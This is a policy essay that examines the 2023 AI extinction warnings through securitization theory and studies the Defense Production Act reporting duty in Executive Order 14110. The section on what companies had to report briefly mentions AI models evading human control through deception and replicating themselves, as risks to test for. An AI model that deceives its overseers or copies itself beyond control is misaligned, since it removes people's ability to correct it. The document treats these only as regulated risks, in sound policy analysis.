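# Did the 2023 warnings about AI risk lead to extraordinary measures or to normal policy?

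## The 2023 warnings and how securitization theory recognises an extraordinary measure

In 2023 leading AI researchers, the heads of several AI companies and some senior politicians said publicly that advanced artificial intelligence might endanger humanity. Over the next three years governments and companies introduced reporting duties, voluntary commitments, safety institutes, international declarations and eventually laws on AI. It is not obvious whether these measures resemble emergency action or ordinary regulation. States that believe they face a mortal danger have at times detained people without charge, suspended elections or taken control of factories. To make medicines or aircraft safer, governments usually write rules, take comments on them and defend them in court.

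Whether a measure is extraordinary is a separate question from whether the danger is real or the measure is any good. A government can use routine procedure to deal with a real danger, and it can suspend its constitution because of a danger that doesn't exist.

Political scientists use securitization theory to distinguish extraordinary measures from normal policy. According to the theory, an issue becomes a security issue when somebody presents it as a threat to survival and others accept this, and their acceptance makes action outside the ordinary rules possible. Scholars who use the theory disagree about how far outside the rules an action must go to count as extraordinary, so the answer for AI depends heavily on whose standard one applies.

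### The warnings

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, called on every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilization. The letter's other proposals were more moderate, and a legislature could adopt them through normal lawmaking. They were regulators for AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, audits, liability for harm and public money for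 safety research.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, though their companies were building the systems they were warning about. The statement did not propose any action.

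Two politicians gave the warning in official speeches that autumn, around Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in London on 26 October that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of it completely. He also said that people need not lose sleep over this now, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, said at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger the existence of humanity. She then argued that harms already happening could also feel existential to the people who suffer them, such as an elderly patient who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

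### What the theory describes

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out the standard form of securitization theory in *Security* (1998). Scholars call them and their collaborators the Copenhagen School. They objected to restricting security studies to armies and borders, and argued that security is a particular type of politics that can apply to almost any issue, including economic, social and environmental ones.

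Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival, so that action outside ordinary rules becomes acceptable. It starts with a securitizing move, in which a securitizing actor publicly claims that something threatens survival and needs an urgent response. The referent object is whatever the actor says needs protection, usually a state or a nation, though in the AI warnings it was humanity. The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs, such as legislators, other governments or the public, and they may refuse. Normal politics consists of decisions that people make under existing rules and can debate, bargain over, challenge in court and reverse. An extraordinary measure, by contrast, overrides or suspends a rule that would otherwise bind the actor, with the threat as its justification.

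For Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, a full securitization has three components: an existential threat, emergency action, and an effect on relations between the parties that comes from "breaking free of rules". *Securitization, Terror and Control* (Bright 2012) quotes their examples of what an actor can gain in this way: secrecy, taxes or conscription, limits on otherwise inviolable rights, and the concentration of a society's energy and resources on one task. Buzan and his co-authors also described a typical plot with an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out.

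The 2023 warnings fit that plot unevenly. The March letter has every element, with loss of control as the threat, a race between laboratories that the signatories thought was already out of hand, and a moratorium as the way out. The May statement has only the threat. Sunak presented the threat in his speech but added a reassurance that removed most of the urgency, which is unusual for a securitizing actor. Harris kept the urgency but applied it to so many different harms that no single emergency measure could have addressed them all.

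It also matters whose conduct the speaker wants to change. Bright sorts the rules that securitization can break into restraints and behaviours. When the rule is a restraint, the securitizing actor, such as a government, points to a threat in order to do something that law or public opinion would otherwise forbid. When the rule is an established pattern of behaviour, the actor wants the audience to act differently. Environmental campaigners, for example, ask whole societies to consume less. Most signatories of the March letter likewise had no powers of their own to enlarge and wanted laboratories and governments to change their behaviour. A government that cited the same danger to claim new authority over laboratories would be trying to loosen a restraint, and the theory's concern about unchecked power really applies only in that case.

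Critics have long complained that the audience can be hard to identify. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* describes one remedy, looking for the "enabling audience" whose agreement empowers somebody to act. It also covers Paul Roe's work on the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair obtained Parliament's formal agreement without winning the public's moral support. By the same reasoning, a poll in which most people say they fear extinction from AI is weak evidence of securitization. The audiences that matter most are the legislatures, courts and foreign governments whose consent a given measure requires.

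Buzan and Wæver later coined the term macrosecuritization for securitization above the level of the single state. Bright notes that they include terrorism in this class, and that a threat this broad can be connected to a huge range of narrower policies, not all of which are accepted. The referent object is even wider in the case of AI. Nathan Sears has studied failed macrosecuritization, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells have applied securitization theory to the US executive order on AI of October 2023.

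### Does a rule have to break?

The 1998 book gives two answers to whether a securitization requires emergency measures, and Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, compares the passages. On page 26, the three components make emergency action and rule-breaking part of what a securitization is. One page earlier, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde write that they "do not push the demand so high" as to require anyone to adopt an emergency measure. Somebody only has to argue that there is an existential threat, and the argument has to gain enough resonance to make emergency measures legitimate. Page 26 also says that the actor will "typically" override rules, and Floyd points out that "typically" is weaker than "always", just as making a step legitimate is weaker than making it necessary. On page 31, the audience decides whether a securitization succeeds. Buzan and Wæver's 2003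 definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), is looser still, because the shared belief in a threat need only "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures".

These passages contain two different tests. The rule-breaking test requires someone to adopt a measure that breaks free of ordinary rules. The acceptance test requires only that the threat claim win enough support to make rule-breaking legitimate. Floyd reconciles them by reading the book as describing three stages. A public claim by itself is only a securitizing move, the issue becomes securitized once a relevant audience accepts the claim, and the securitization succeeds once extraordinary measures follow. On this reading, there are many securitizations, but far fewer succeed.

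The acceptance test is hard to apply. Mark Salter, a critic of the original theory whose argument Bright takes up, observed that a failed securitization and an accepted one that leads to no policy look the same from outside, because resonance is too unstable to measure. A minister who agrees with a warning about extinction and then does nothing may have accepted it, or may only have been polite. Bright reports that in practice many researchers therefore use actual rule-breaking as the sign of success. Some take this to be what the theory means. *The Swedish Covid-19 strategy and voluntary compliance*, for instance, treats extraordinary measures as the main indicator that a state has recognised a serious threat. It also cautions that states differ in their constitutions and in how they organise themselves for a crisis. A step that needs emergency powers in one country may be within a ministry's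 everyday authority in another, so the measure alone does not show whether it is exceptional.

### The legal test

If rule-breaking is the standard, one needs to know what it looks like in a parliamentary democracy. The Copenhagen School's picture of the exception, on Floyd's account, goes back to the German jurist Carl Schmitt. In that picture the executive has an inherent authority to decide both that an emergency exists and what to do about it. Floyd thinks few securitizations now take this form. In the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal scholars described something different: a parliament that wants to override ordinary law in an emergency passes a new law stating what the government may do, and so preserves the rule of law in a changed form. Drawing on their work, Floyd holds that an exception occurs in a liberal democracy in any of three situations:

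1. The legislature passes new laws to govern the crisis, and these are permissible only in the context of the threat. In some states an independent judiciary has a say in whether they are.
2. The executive receives emergency powers, possibly new ones, to govern the crisis, and these too are permissible only in the context of the threat.
3. The state turns its existing security apparatus, or its existing emergency legislation, on issues that are new or that it has not dealt with before.

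Non-exceptional measures, by contrast, are those possible within existing legislation that is not emergency legislation. This is the legal test.

Without the phrase about permissibility, every safety statute passed after an accident would count as an exception. The phrase requires us to ask whether the legislature could have passed the law if nobody had claimed a threat to survival. For most regulation of private companies, it could have. Floyd's two definitions also leave a gap, since an ordinary new statute is neither permissible only because of a threat nor, when passed, possible within existing legislation. The sensible reading is that such a law is normal politics, because legislatures make new law all the time, and opponents can amend it, sue over it or repeal it.

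The legal test is much easier to meet through existing emergency legislation, because the issue only has to be new. If a president uses an old emergency statute, exactly as its text allows, on an industry that no predecessor applied it to, the measure passes the legal test but fails the rule-breaking test, because it breaks no rule. The weight that result deserves seems to depend on what the government used the statute to do, since it can use one to seize a factory or to send out a questionnaire.

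Floyd offers a different standard for non-state actors and autocracies, and concedes that it is vague. A measure is exceptional under this standard if most reasonable persons would agree that it is, judging mostly by the harm it causes, risks or intends, or by the level of violence. Floyd's later *Symposium introduction*, on the ethics of security, applies a similar idea more generally. It concentrates on measures that most reasonable persons would ordinarily consider unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence involved. An AI company's promise to test its models falls far short of that standard.

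### Floyd's own criterion

Floyd defines the exception with some care, but argues in the 2016 article that securitization does not need one. Under her action-and-justification test, securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, the securitizing actor or someone acting on its instructions then changes their behaviour, and the securitizing actor justifies that change by reference to the threat it declared. The action can be subtle. Adding a new dimension to an existing policy is enough, even if no new institution is created.

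Floyd's first reason for giving up a fixed threshold is that it conflicts with the theory's constructivism. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called their approach "radically constructivist regarding security", meaning that nothing is a security issue until people make it one. Felix Ciută objected in 2009 that scholars who believe this cannot also lay down which responses qualify, because the people who practise security should decide when they are doing it. Floyd calls this fault a constructivist deficit and tries to repair it by making the criterion flexible enough to follow whatever practitioners do.

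Her other, empirical reason is that researchers have found security policies without exceptional measures in migration, the environment, climate, counter-terrorism, European border control and HIV/AIDS. A theory that classes all of these as failures describes very little of what governments do in the name of security. Floyd drops the requirement of an existential threat for the same reason, since governments regularly treat threats to welfare as security matters. She also drops the requirement that an audience approve. A government can act against the wishes of the people it says it is protecting, and it may have nothing left to do if the source of a threat heeds a warning and backs down.

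Floyd's account also changes how one classifies the 2023 warnings. In her terms, only someone who can act on a threat, or instruct others to act, is a securitizing actor. A pressure group that uses the language of security is making a "securitizing request". The March letter was therefore mostly a request, addressed to laboratories and governments. The May statement is harder to classify, because several of its signatories ran laboratories and could have changed their companies' conduct themselves. Because Sunak and Harris held office, their speeches fit Floyd's definition of a securitizing move better than either open letter does.

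One obvious objection is that the test is too broad. If any change of behaviour counts as long as the actor cites the threat, it is hard to distinguish securitization from putting an issue on the agenda and making policy about it. Floyd anticipates this and replies that it is a problem only for scholars who believe they know what security means better than its practitioners do. That reply is open to doubt. The criminologist Ian Loader, commenting on Floyd's later book in the same symposium, points out that security actors commonly dispute or deny that they are securitizing an issue, sometimes while doing so. The term is nearly always applied by observers. A test that relies on officials' own descriptions will therefore miss emergency powers that they have reasons to present as routine, and will too readily count routine measures as extraordinary when officials describe them that way.

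The action-and-justification test is still useful for AI because it separates a change in conduct from the reason for it, and the two are easy to confuse. If a measure passes this test but fails the legal and rule-breaking tests, somebody acted because of the warnings, and ordinary means were enough.

### Where scholars draw the line

Securitization scholars mostly disagree about measures that fall between martial law and a minor administrative change. Salter, who studied counter-terrorism programmes, proposed to make new executive powers the threshold. This proposal requires public debate, an audience that accepts both the threat claim and the measures, and a response that gives the securitizing agent new or emergency powers. Continuing an existing policy is not enough. Floyd objects that a new policy could meet this definition without being a response to the threat, since the government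 may have intended to launch it anyway. The objection is strong in AI policy, where officials had been drafting strategies, standards and bills for years before the 2023 warnings about extinction.

Michael Williams raised a problem of scale with Salter's proposal that new policy is the mark of securitization. He asked whether minor regulatory changes count when officials make them in explicit security language, or whether the word should be reserved for more spectacular decisions. Floyd thinks Salter has already answered this by specifying that the policy must be new and that the power must go to the securitizing actor. But a minor rule can be new, and it can give an agency a small power that it lacked before. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* notes the same difficulty with a proposal to treat policy change as the indicator of securitization, because policy changes by degrees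 and there is no obvious cut-off. Williams's question remains open, and it matters for AI, where many of the measures are small.

Roe moved attention from the content of a law to the way it passes. A government can push a bill through in days with hardly any debate, and Roe argues that such fast-tracking can be part of extraordinary politics, even though legislation looks like the opposite of the exception. Bright similarly includes restraints on how decisions are made among the rules that can be broken in response to a threat. Floyd accepts the observation but denies that it changes the theory, because the standard is still an extraordinary measure, whether it lies in a law's content or in how the law passes. In practice, this means checking a law's passage as well as its content, since a mild law may have skipped the normal stages of consultation, committee work and debate, and a severe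 one may have gone through them all.

In *What's in an act?* (2011), Jef Huysmans contends that banal practices and devices, which he calls "little security nothings", have heavily displaced the dramatic speech and the decisive act. Security builds up through databases, forms and checks, without any single moment when someone breaks a rule. Tugba Basaran's work on law, as *‘Securitization’ revisited* describes it, supports this by showing that governments have used ordinary statutes to create airport waiting zones that look exceptional to the people held there. If Huysmans and Basaran are right, the rule-breaking test will miss much of what security does to people. Wæver asked in reply how Huysmans can recognise these routines as security once the distinctive form has gone. Floyd places her own criterion between the two. She still requires a definite moment of action, but the action no longer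 has to be exceptional.

Another response to the same evidence is that some of it was never about security. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) argues that risk politics has its own logic. Securitization deals with a threat, a direct cause of harm that one might defeat or keep out, while riskification deals with the conditions that make harm possible. Riskification leads to lasting programmes of precaution that reduce the threatened party's vulnerability and strengthen its capacity to govern itself. Corry developed this distinction by studying climate change, the closest precedent for AI in the scale of the warnings. Oels (2012) concludes that the securitization of climate change failed by the Copenhagen School's standard, as there is no evidence of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), Chris Methmann and Delf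 Rothe reach a compatible finding. They find that apocalyptic images are common in global climate politics but rarely lead to exceptional measures, and mostly advance a scheme of risk management. They also argue that the everyday management of risk depends on large threat claims for its legitimacy.

Floyd rejects riskification for the same reason as the fixed threshold. The analyst decides whether practitioners are doing risk or security without asking how they see it themselves. This is a fair objection to the label but a weaker one to the distinction, which we can draw from the measures alone. A permanent duty to assess and report hazards differs from a temporary power to detain, whatever officials call them. The distinction matters for AI because a negative result on the rule-breaking test could mean either that governments ignored the warnings or that they took them seriously and responded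 with precaution.

### Two cases outside AI

Trying the tests on clear cases first makes them easier to trust. Britain's detention of suspects without charge between 2001 and 2005, which Bright describes in detail, was clearly an extraordinary measure. After the September 2001 attacks, the security services suspected a number of foreign nationals in Britain of posing an imminent threat. Prosecution was difficult because hard evidence was scarce, some surveillance material was not admissible in court, and the services did not want to reveal their methods. Deportation was difficult because the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in the Chahal case that a state may not send people to countries where they might face torture. Parliament therefore passed the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which let the Home Secretary indefinitely detain a foreign national whom he reasonably believed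 to be a risk to national security and suspected of being a terrorist. Sixteen men were detained under the act. To make this lawful, Britain expressly derogated from the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights.

All four tests give a positive result, even though a legislature voted for the act. The government suspended a rule that bound it and said so in a formal notice, which satisfies the rule-breaking test. Parliament accepted the threat claim. The law was permissible only because of the emergency, since the convention allows this kind of derogation only in war or in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Ministers acted on the threat they had named and cited it as the reason.

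In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the policy. The judges accepted that there was an emergency, but held that detention was disproportionate to it, and discriminatory because it applied only to foreigners. So an audience can accept a threat and still reject the measure, which the simple form of the acceptance test does not allow for. Bright also points out that the government could “have broken the bar on deportation or the rules on evidence and secrecy in criminal trials, but instead it broke the right to liberty. Bright concludes that a threat claim, even an accepted one, does not settle which rule will be broken, because that depends on which rule is weakest at the time.

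Three months after the judgment, the government replaced detention with control orders, which combined curfews, daily reporting to the police, checks on visitors and limits on internet use. The government argued that the orders needed no derogation because each restricted a person's liberty without removing it entirely. Members of Parliament had so little time to debate the bill that one senior opposition lawyer called the process grotesque. Yet the main instrument, electronic tagging, was not new. Britain already tagged tens of thousands of people on bail or parole, a review committee had suggested restrictions short of detention in 2003, and the Home Office had rejected tagging for terrorist suspects less than a year before adopting it. Exceptional policy often seems to consist of existing tools used in new and harsher ways. If a plan for a measure existed before the threat claim, that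 is a reason to doubt that the claim produced the measure, but it does not prove that the measure is ordinary.

The reporting of drug side effects is at the other end. In the United States, a company that runs a clinical trial must tell the Food and Drug Administration about any suspected side effect that is serious and unexpected within fifteen calendar days, or within seven if it is fatal or life-threatening. The duty rests on the ordinary food and drug statute. The agency wrote the detailed rules through its usual procedure, with public notice and comment, and companies can challenge them in court. The government did not break any rule that binds it, and nobody argued that it should be allowed to, so the duty is clearly not an extraordinary measure under the rule-breaking and acceptance tests. In Corry's terms it is close to a pure case of precaution, because it is permanent, is meant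 to find hazards before anyone knows they exist, and gives the state more information about an industry.

The other two tests need more care here. American drug law owes much of its present strength to amendments that Congress passed in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The amendments were new law in response to a danger, and they fail the legal test only because Congress could have passed them without any such disaster. The action-and-justification test comes closer to a false positive, because legislators named a danger, acted, and gave the danger as their reason, which meets the three conditions as written. Floyd's further requirement, that practitioners regard what they are doing as security policy, excludes the case because drug regulators regard their work as drug safety. In AI policy, officials use the words "safety" and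 "security" almost interchangeably, so this requirement will exclude few cases, and a positive result on this test alone should count for little.

Kirk and McDonald (2021), in *The Politics of Exceptionalism*, started from emergency measures and worked back to the reasons for them. They examined pandemic lockdowns and border closures in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand in March 2020, and found that leaders justified similar extreme measures in markedly different ways. Talk of war and existential threat was not the only way to justify them. An extraordinary measure on AI would therefore not by itself show that the extinction warnings had worked, because the government might have had some other threat in mind, such as a foreign rival.

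### Six questions for each measure

The disputes and the trial cases come down to a handful of facts that one can look up for any measure.

- **What was its legal basis?** A new statute, an existing regulatory statute, an emergency or defence power, or no law at all. This decides most of the legal test. If the basis is an emergency or defence power, it also matters whether anyone had used that power on a comparable issue before.
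- **Which rule did it override?** The answer should name a rule that would otherwise have bound the actor, as the right to liberty bound the British government in 2001. A burden on companies is not enough, because all regulation burdens somebody.
- **What scrutiny did the measure skip?** Consultation, parliamentary debate, publication and court review are the usual candidates. Roe's fast-tracked laws show up here even when their contents are mild.
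- **What new power arose, and who holds it?** This is Salter's criterion. Williams's worry about scale applies to it, so the size of the power deserves a description along with its existence: a power to ask for information differs from a power to forbid.
- **What threat did the actor name?** The relevant evidence is the justification that came with the measure itself, in its text or from those who adopted it, and not what campaigners had said some months earlier. Danger to humanity, danger to one nation's security and harm to consumers are different answers.
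- **Was the measure already planned before 2023?** If officials had drafted it, or a legislature was already considering it, the warnings may have changed its timing or its wording without having caused it.

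## The duty to report large AI models under the Defense Production Act

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind private companies only where a statute already gives the president power over them. Most of this order told agencies to write guidelines, plans and reports. Section 4.2 was the main exception, because it required companies to inform the government about their largest models. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The requirement looks like the clearest emergency measure among the early responses to the warnings if judged only by the statute's name.

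### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two duties. One applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". A foundation model learns from broad data and can do many tasks. The order counted it as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and performed well, or could be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such a model might, for example, help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The last of these risks is very close to what the March letter had warned about.

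These companies had to report their current and planned training runs and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model) and how they guarded the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, and what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests of whether the model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

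The other duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power.

Nothing in section 4.2 allowed Commerce to stop a training run, delay a release or demand changes to a model.

### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

Biden told Commerce to define which models and clusters the duties covered, and he set provisional thresholds until it did. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one addition), or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

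A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments from which the model learns. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then performs about four more per parameter to calculate how each parameter should change.

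Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is 38 per cent of the threshold, so the reporting duty would not have covered one of the largest openly available models of its time. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. The total also depends on how a company counts operations. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, and counting that step as one operation instead of two would halve the total. In 2024 Commerce proposed counting it as two, which matches the rule of thumb.

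A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Large training runs often achieve only around 40 per cent of that speed, which would make it 29 days. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the period, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the cluster would need about 100,000 of them. The order did not specify a precision, and the chip is twice as fast at 8 bits, so 50,000 might have been enough. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.1.

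The reporting thresholds were well above most of what existed in 2023. Even in September 2024, the Commerce Department wrote that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The duty mostly concerned models that companies had not built yet, which explains why it covered plans as well as finished work.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and studies defence industries, carried out the order in two stages. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed a rule to make this one-time survey an ongoing requirement. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced*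 (2024) dates the release to 9 September, and the full text appeared two days later in the Federal Register (2024), with a month for public comment.

Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it planned a training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above the threshold within six months of the email's due date. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The company would have 14 days to complete an answer that the bureau found incomplete, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop emailing.

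The bureau also raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters, but it no longer required the machines to share one data centre, which might bring in others. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. It added a broad category to the subjects that Biden had listed, covering other information about the safety and reliability of models, or about activities or risks "that present concerns to U.S. national security". The bureau presented this category in its explanation as a requirement of the order, although section 4.2 contains no such item. The bureau's questions would have to address the listed topics but "may not be limited to" them.

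Few companies would have had to answer. The bureau estimated that between zero and fifteen exceeded the thresholds, and that respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the work. With fifteen respondents, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The bureau would have treated the answers as confidential, as the Defense Production Act generally requires.

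In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2024) wrote that the rule would require little more of companies than a few emails. He still thought it might be the most important AI regulation in the country so far, because the government would learn about the most advanced models continuously, could choose its own questions and could enforce the answers. The leading companies had already promised to share some safety information, but those promises were voluntary and nobody could enforce them. Failure to comply with the rule could bring civil or criminal penalties, though these were not large. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives $10,000 as the maximum fine for withholding information under the Defense Production Act, which is trivial next to the cost of a training run of this size.

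Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting itself in their public comments. Bullock reports that Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, some changes to the definitions and secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group that the rule would not have covered, objected that the government was using an emergency statute when there was no emergency.

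### What became of the rule

Bullock predicted in October 2024 that the reporting requirements would remain unless the next administration scrapped them. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. AGORA, a database of AI policy, now lists the order as defunct.

The fate of the proposed rule is harder to establish, because the bureau does not seem to have announced a decision. AGORA's database entry on the rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), shows that it was still unfinished in mid-November 2024, two months before the revocation. The rule is not among the Commerce Department's entries in the *Regulatory Reform Report*, the federal government's list of regulatory and deregulatory actions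 completed in fiscal year 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a trade law firm's summary of the department's 2025 plans, does not list it among the forthcoming or withdrawn rules. That summary is selective, so the omission proves little by itself, but all the evidence suggests that the rule lapsed without ever taking effect. Because a proposed rule is not binding, the survey of January 2024 is apparently the only report that companies ever had to make under section 4.2(a).

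The power to conduct the survey comes from the statute, so it remained after the order ended. In August 2025 the Department of Commerce (2025) asked for comments on its request to the White House budget office about the general survey programme that the bureau had intended to use for AI. A later administration could therefore send AI companies another questionnaire without reviving Biden's order, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. As of August 2026, most of the Act's authorities were due to expire on 30 September, and a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend them to 2031.

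### A power to ask and a power to direct

The Defense Production Act contains several powers of very different strength, but critics and defenders of the order often wrote about the Act as if it were a single power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* describes each power in turn.

Title I is the part that resembles wartime control of industry. It lets the president require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of all its other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, but priority contracts are common. The Defense Department puts a priority clause into nearly every eligible order, and federal agencies used Title I at least 73 times in response to COVID-19 between March 2020 and September 2021. Title III instead lets the government support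 industries needed for national defence through loans, purchases and subsidies.

Biden based the reporting duty on section 705, in Title VII, rather than on either of these. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information needed to administer the Act from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". This includes the power to require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. An earlier president had delegated this authority to the Commerce Department long before, and the bureau normally uses it for industrial base assessments. It sends companies in a sector a compulsory questionnaire about production, staff, finances, suppliers and research, then writes a study of how well the sector could support national defence. Bullock found that it did one of these assessments on artificial intelligence in 1994.

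Before the government can use section 705, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and adequate data must not be available from another federal agency. The information must also serve the Act, which means it must relate to national defence. Congress has broadened the definition of national defence since 1950, when it covered the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defence. It now also covers energy production, space, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

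Earlier assessments were single studies with an end date, whereas the AI rule would have continued indefinitely. Bullock regards this as the main novelty, but it was not the first recurring duty to report to the bureau. American firms must also report every year on arms sales that come with offset agreements worth more than $5 million (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements*, 2026). An offset is a side deal that the foreign buyer demands, such as a local factory. This is a limited precedent, because a separate section of the Act covers offsets and requires an annual report to Congress about them, and Congress had enacted nothing comparable for AI.

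### Foreign customers of cloud companies

Another part of section 4.2, which applied to a narrower group of companies, did rest on emergency powers. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, so a foreign developer can train a model on American machines without buying any. Biden directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring these providers to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that might be useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and the training run. Providers would have to obtain the same information from foreign resellers and cut off any that refused. Resellers would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities and record their names, means of payment, email addresses and the IP addresses they logged in from.

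Until Commerce chose its own criteria, developers had to report a model only if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of the size described above. Section 4.2(a) had treated large models and large clusters as separate grounds for reporting.

For this provision Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He relied on the emergency that Barack Obama had declared in April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, writing that "additional steps must be taken" to deal with it, and did not declare a new one about AI. He authorised Commerce to use all the powers that the statute gives the president. The order also built on an earlier amendment, Executive Order 13984, which Trump had issued in January 2021 to address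 foreign misuse of American cloud services.

Commerce followed ordinary procedure even here. It published a proposed rule in January 2024 and planned to finish it that December, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *In-Transit Shipments, Import Restrictions, Export Controls Among New Rules on DOC Docket*. The firm's later summary of the 2025 agenda does not mention the rule, and there is no sign that it took effect.

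### Misuse of an emergency law?

Soon after Biden signed the order, opposition to the reporting duty began. Over the following months, prominent Republican officeholders repeatedly said that he had used the Defense Production Act unlawfully, and people in Washington widely discussed a lawsuit. In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the Act, titled "Mission Critical: Restoring National Security as the Focus of Defense Production Act Reauthorization". The title suggests that the organisers thought the Act had lost its focus on national security. The Congressional Research Service prepared testimony for the hearing under the same title.

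A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, argues that Biden had no authority for important parts of his order, because the text of the Act and its definition of national defence confine it to a limited purpose and earlier presidents used it for tangible shortages and production crises. It also warns that if a president can regulate AI through a law about defence production, later presidents can do the same to other industries. Americans for Prosperity Foundation made a similar argument in its comment on the rule. Unease about section 705 predates AI policy. Bullock recalls that when George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he objected to its use in peacetime to collect data from businesses, which he thought intrusive.

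Bullock considers these concerns legitimate policy objections but weak legal ones. The Act does not limit the government to one-time surveys or to increasing military production. Presidents of both parties had used its authorities for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. The former federal judge Jamie Baker had reached a similar view of the statute before the order was drafted. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a 2021 report for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, he wrote that the Act is about more than "commandeering" and that its application to AI could be substantial. He expected a survey of AI companies to be controversial, but considered the authority in section 705 strong.

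Bullock and Baker seem to have the better argument about the January 2024 survey, because the government asked a specific set of companies about a technology with obvious military uses, which is what section 705 is for. The proposed rule is a closer call than Bullock acknowledges. The Act requires somebody to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and an indefinite series of questions, on topics the bureau expressly declined to limit, seems unlikely to meet that requirement. A court might have told the bureau to narrow its list, but it would have been less likely to hold that the government could not ask at all.

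No court had to decide the question. Probably only a company covered by the rule would have had standing to sue, and none seemed inclined to.

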